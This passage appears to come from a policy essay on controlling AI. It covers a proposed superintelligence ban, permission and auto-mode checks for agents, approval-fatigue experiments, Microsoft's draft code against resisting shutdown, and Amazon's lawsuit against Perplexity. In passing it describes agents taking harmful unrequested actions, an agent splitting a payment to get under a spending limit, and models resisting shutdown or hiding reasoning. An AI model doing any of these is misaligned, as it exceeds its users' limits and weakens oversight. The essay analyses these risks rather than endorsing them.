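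The signatories' case rests on harm being both irreversible and borne by third parties. If a system escapes human control, people may be unable to regain control, and the consequences would affect billions who never chose to use the system. No one could complain afterwards to a body able to put things right.

Option value supports waiting here, but the size of the benefit depends on how much people learn while waiting. Suppose that delaying superintelligence by a year would allow research that cuts the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that would save an expected 800,000 lives. Suppose also that superintelligence would prevent 1 per cent of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. The delay would then lead to 600,000 deaths that superintelligence would have prevented, so waiting would be slightly better. If the research cut the risk by only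 half as much, waiting would be worse. Nobody can estimate these figures reliably, and people who disagree about the prohibition often disagree about them.

Critics consider the proposal too vague to enforce. A regulator can't easily tell in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, and a ban imposed only after proof would come too late. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but it might also stop harmless systems that could design medicines. Supporters can reply that legislators often start with a goal and work out the thresholds later.

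The first condition for lifting the ban may also be very hard to meet. Scientists might need to study systems close to superintelligence before they could agree on how to control them, and the ban might forbid companies to build those systems. The statement doesn't name anyone to decide when a consensus exists, so a determined minority of scientists could keep the ban in place by continuing to disagree, much as one landowner can hold up a park by refusing to sell. An authority that licenses medicines, by contrast, eventually has to answer an application.

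The most serious practical objection is that if only the United States adopted the prohibition, its companies would stop while Chinese ones continued, and Americans would face the same danger with less influence over it. The statement's supporters therefore generally want an international agreement. They point out that training the largest models takes huge data centres and specialised chips that only a few companies make, so inspectors could watch for violations. Inspection would become harder if developers found ways to train equally capable models with far fewer chips.

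## Permission rules for AI agents

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for someone by using tools, such as those for opening web pages, running commands or sending emails. Its designers have to decide what it may do without asking. They can approve a list of actions and block everything else, which is a default ban with standing exceptions. They can make it ask for approval before each action, which is a default ban that the user lifts one action at a time. Or they can let it act until someone interrupts it, which is a right of objection.

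A ban in software is easier to enforce than a ban in law. A lender can ignore Article 22 of the GDPR and may not be caught, but an agent with no access to a bank card can't pay for anything. The weak point is that users can consent to lift the ban, as American bank customers could with overdrafts.

### Booking a trip under three rules

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon and a hotel there, cancel an earlier hotel reservation and email the itinerary to a colleague. The table shows what the user has to do under each rule.

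| Step | Approved list | Approval requests | Interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare prices on 20 websites | List the sites in advance | Approve 20 visits | Nothing |
| Read her calendar | List the calendar in advance | Approve once | Nothing |
| Pay for the flight and the hotel | Set a spending limit in advance, or pay herself | Approve two payments | Stop the agent before it pays, if something is wrong |
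| Cancel the earlier hotel | Allow cancellations in advance, or cancel it herself | Approve once | Stop the agent before it cancels the wrong one |
| Email the colleague | List the address in advance | Approve once | Stop the agent before it sends a mistake |

Suppose the agent picks the wrong Friday for a non-refundable ticket. If the agent must ask for approval, the user can catch the mistake on the payment screen, but this is the 22nd request she has seen, so she may approve it without checking. If she can only interrupt the agent, she has to be watching at the right moment. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, the median stretch of uninterrupted work in early 2026 lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who left to make tea might find the ticket already bought.

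With an approved list, the user doesn't have to pay attention during the task, but she has to foresee what the agent will need. If the cheapest flight is on an airline's site that she forgot to list, she will have to spend more or step in. She can avoid this by allowing every website and any payment, but then the list no longer protects her.

### What users do with approval requests

The best usage data come from Anthropic and mostly concern software engineers, who can often test an agent's work before relying on it. Travellers can't test a hotel booking in the same way.

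Claude Code originally asked for approval before every command and every file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default, but one that prevents users from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests, which could mean that those actions were fine. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, so they don't approve everything. People also have preferences about plans, whereas most single commands give them little to disagree with.

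Many users found ways to avoid the permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off entirely.

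An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), examined how users' habits change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns (from when the agent starts working to when it stops), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

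The reasons people gave for interrupting only partly support this. According to Anthropic's analysis, which Claude itself carried out, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other common reasons were that users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. These users were mostly managing the quality of the work. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the figures don't show how many dangerous actions went ahead while nobody was watching.

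An agent can also stop to ask the user a question. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches. In the Lisbon example, the agent might ask whether the user prefers a cheap hotel by the airport or a more expensive one near the conference. This helps when the agent is unsure, but an agent that has confidently misread the date won't ask about it.

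### Why people stop reading

A user can reasonably skip reading permission requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read, she spends nearly three hours reading for each dangerous one. If her time is worth £30 an hour, that costs her about £83. Even if she would spot every dangerous request, she has a financial reason to read them only if she expects a dangerous action to cost her more than that.

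People also miss rare things when they are looking for them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

Hospitals have studied the problem for decades because prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Many alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often correct. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) came closer to measuring fatigue in a study of 112 primary care clinicians. The clinicians became about 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit.

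Research on computer security suggests that the design of warnings matters as well as their number. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. Chrome users clicked through 70 per cent of warnings about a site's security certificate, while Firefox users clicked through 33 per cent. The two browsers had different users and worded their warnings differently, and Firefox required more clicks to continue. Anthony Vance and colleagues found in 2018 that people obeyed app permission warnings less often over three weeks, but that the decline was slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

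Anthropic tested the effect directly with AI agents. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

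Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few requests. The testers also worked in a test environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them. People guarding their own files or money would probably do better, though the experiment can't show how much better.

### Asking only about what cannot be undone

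A common compromise lets an agent take reversible actions freely but requires approval for payments, deletions and messages. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent released in January 2025, asked users before it placed an order or sent an email, and gave them control of the browser to enter their payment details. In the Lisbon example, this rule would reduce the user's 25 approvals to four. The remaining approvals are for decisions where option value is highest, since a user who refuses a payment can still make it later but may not be able to reverse one already made.

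The reduction in approvals could be larger in longer tasks. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would need about eight approvals if only irreversible actions required them. Claude also made these classifications, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version of a file. A travel or sales agent would probably need to ask much more often.

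Reversibility can be hard to judge from a single action. A hotel booking may be refundable only until midnight. Typing a passport number into an unfamiliar website looks routine, but the user can't make the site delete it. The effect on other people matters too. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets Claude Code run freely on his own code, but goes back to approving each action when Claude reviews colleagues' work.

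Anthropic has since let software make most of these judgements. In "auto mode", a second program checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. The agent then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to ordinary approval requests. Anthropic designed the checker never to approve certain actions, such as sending secret data to an outside address. This resembles an inalienability rule, although the user can get around it by switching to another mode or running the command herself.

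On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans, and in October it announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps. The change replaced a default ban with default permission subject to automated checks. Judging by research on defaults, many users will probably keep the new setting without thinking about it.

In the experiment with the testers, the automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that it had missed, so requiring both checks would have caught barely more than the software alone. The developer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant permission requests, but points out that it still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

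Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping.

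The company argued in February that laws should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The later experiment supports that argument for a stream of similar commands. It provides little evidence about a separate screen that appears only when an agent is about to spend £420, the kind of approval legislators would be more likely to require.

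### Microsoft's draft code on shutdown

A right to interrupt an AI agent is useful only if the agent stops when interrupted. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that bars its AI models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. In Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described the code as a constitution of sorts for future models.

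According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. If the Lisbon flight cost more than the user's spending limit, for example, the agent would have to report that it couldn't book the flight, rather than split the fare into two payments to stay under the limit.

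Requiring an agent to stop when told would give people a stronger right than Article 21 of the GDPR usually does, because compelling grounds for continuing would not override the order. But stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. A user who stops an agent partway through booking a trip may have a flight to Lisbon but no hotel, so the agent also needs to report which steps it has completed.

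Microsoft's 37-page draft code of conduct is meant to guide the development of AI models from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it. A company can also rewrite its own code, and a customer whose agent ignored an order to stop could not enforce the code as law.

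### Whether a website can keep agents out

The user's settings don't protect the businesses that her agent visits. An airline may want to sell only to people, or only through agents it has approved. It could ban agents by default or object to each one. A dispute between Amazon and the AI start-up Perplexity has tested how far American law supports either approach.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent that can shop on Amazon from the user's account. The agent sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store, and it objected again afterwards.

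Amazon also conditionally bans AI agents by default. Its terms of service require agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Comet did not send the label identifying it as an AI agent, so Amazon said it couldn't tell Comet from a human customer.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking, and its Californian equivalent. It relied on a 2016 case that Facebook won against Power Ventures. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court in that case ruled a website can withdraw a company's access by sending it a letter, even if users have shared their passwords with the company. On that precedent, a website could use hacking law to enforce its objection to a particular company.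 In March 2026 a district court called the decision a close one but ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon accounts. The order never took full effect, because the appeals court suspended it during the appeal.

On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the order. Its decision in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, written by Judge Smith (2026), depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the statute applies to a person or company that does so without authorisation. The court considered the agent a tool, and on the evidence before it, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so it concluded that the user was accessing the site. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity to break in.

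The court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, for instance, that Perplexity's agent might not choose the best price or delivery method, but customers who chose to use an agent might not blame Amazon for that. The court thought an order against Perplexity would "impair consumer choice". Amazon also has a competing interest, since it launched its own agents in 2025.

The ruling leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, or on evidence that it controlled the agent more closely. It might not protect an agent that contacts a shop from its developer's computers. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that retailers can set rules for their own sites but can't use these hacking laws against agents that run on a shopper's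 own machine.

A website can ban AI agents by default in its terms, but those terms bind its users, so a shop might have to enforce them by closing its customers' accounts or suing them. Few shops would want to do that. A website can also block agents by technical means, but only if it can recognise them.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against agents' unintended actions (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). A software industry association supported Amazon, complaining that it is unclear when a company is responsible for what its agent does (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, defended the ruling, arguing that users operate the tool. The court rejected Amazon's request on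 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The case continues in the district court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reported on 21 September that Amazon had amended its complaint to say that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company told the appeals court. If Amazon can prove this, it may have the different evidence that the August ruling left room for. Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's AI, from its store.

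A family hotel with a booking page can't afford to detect and block agents one by one, as Amazon can. Requiring agents to identify themselves would make it much cheaper for small businesses to refuse them, since there are far fewer agent developers than websites. It would also help a dominant shop exclude its rivals' agents, or an airline turn away any agent that compares its fares with a competitor's.
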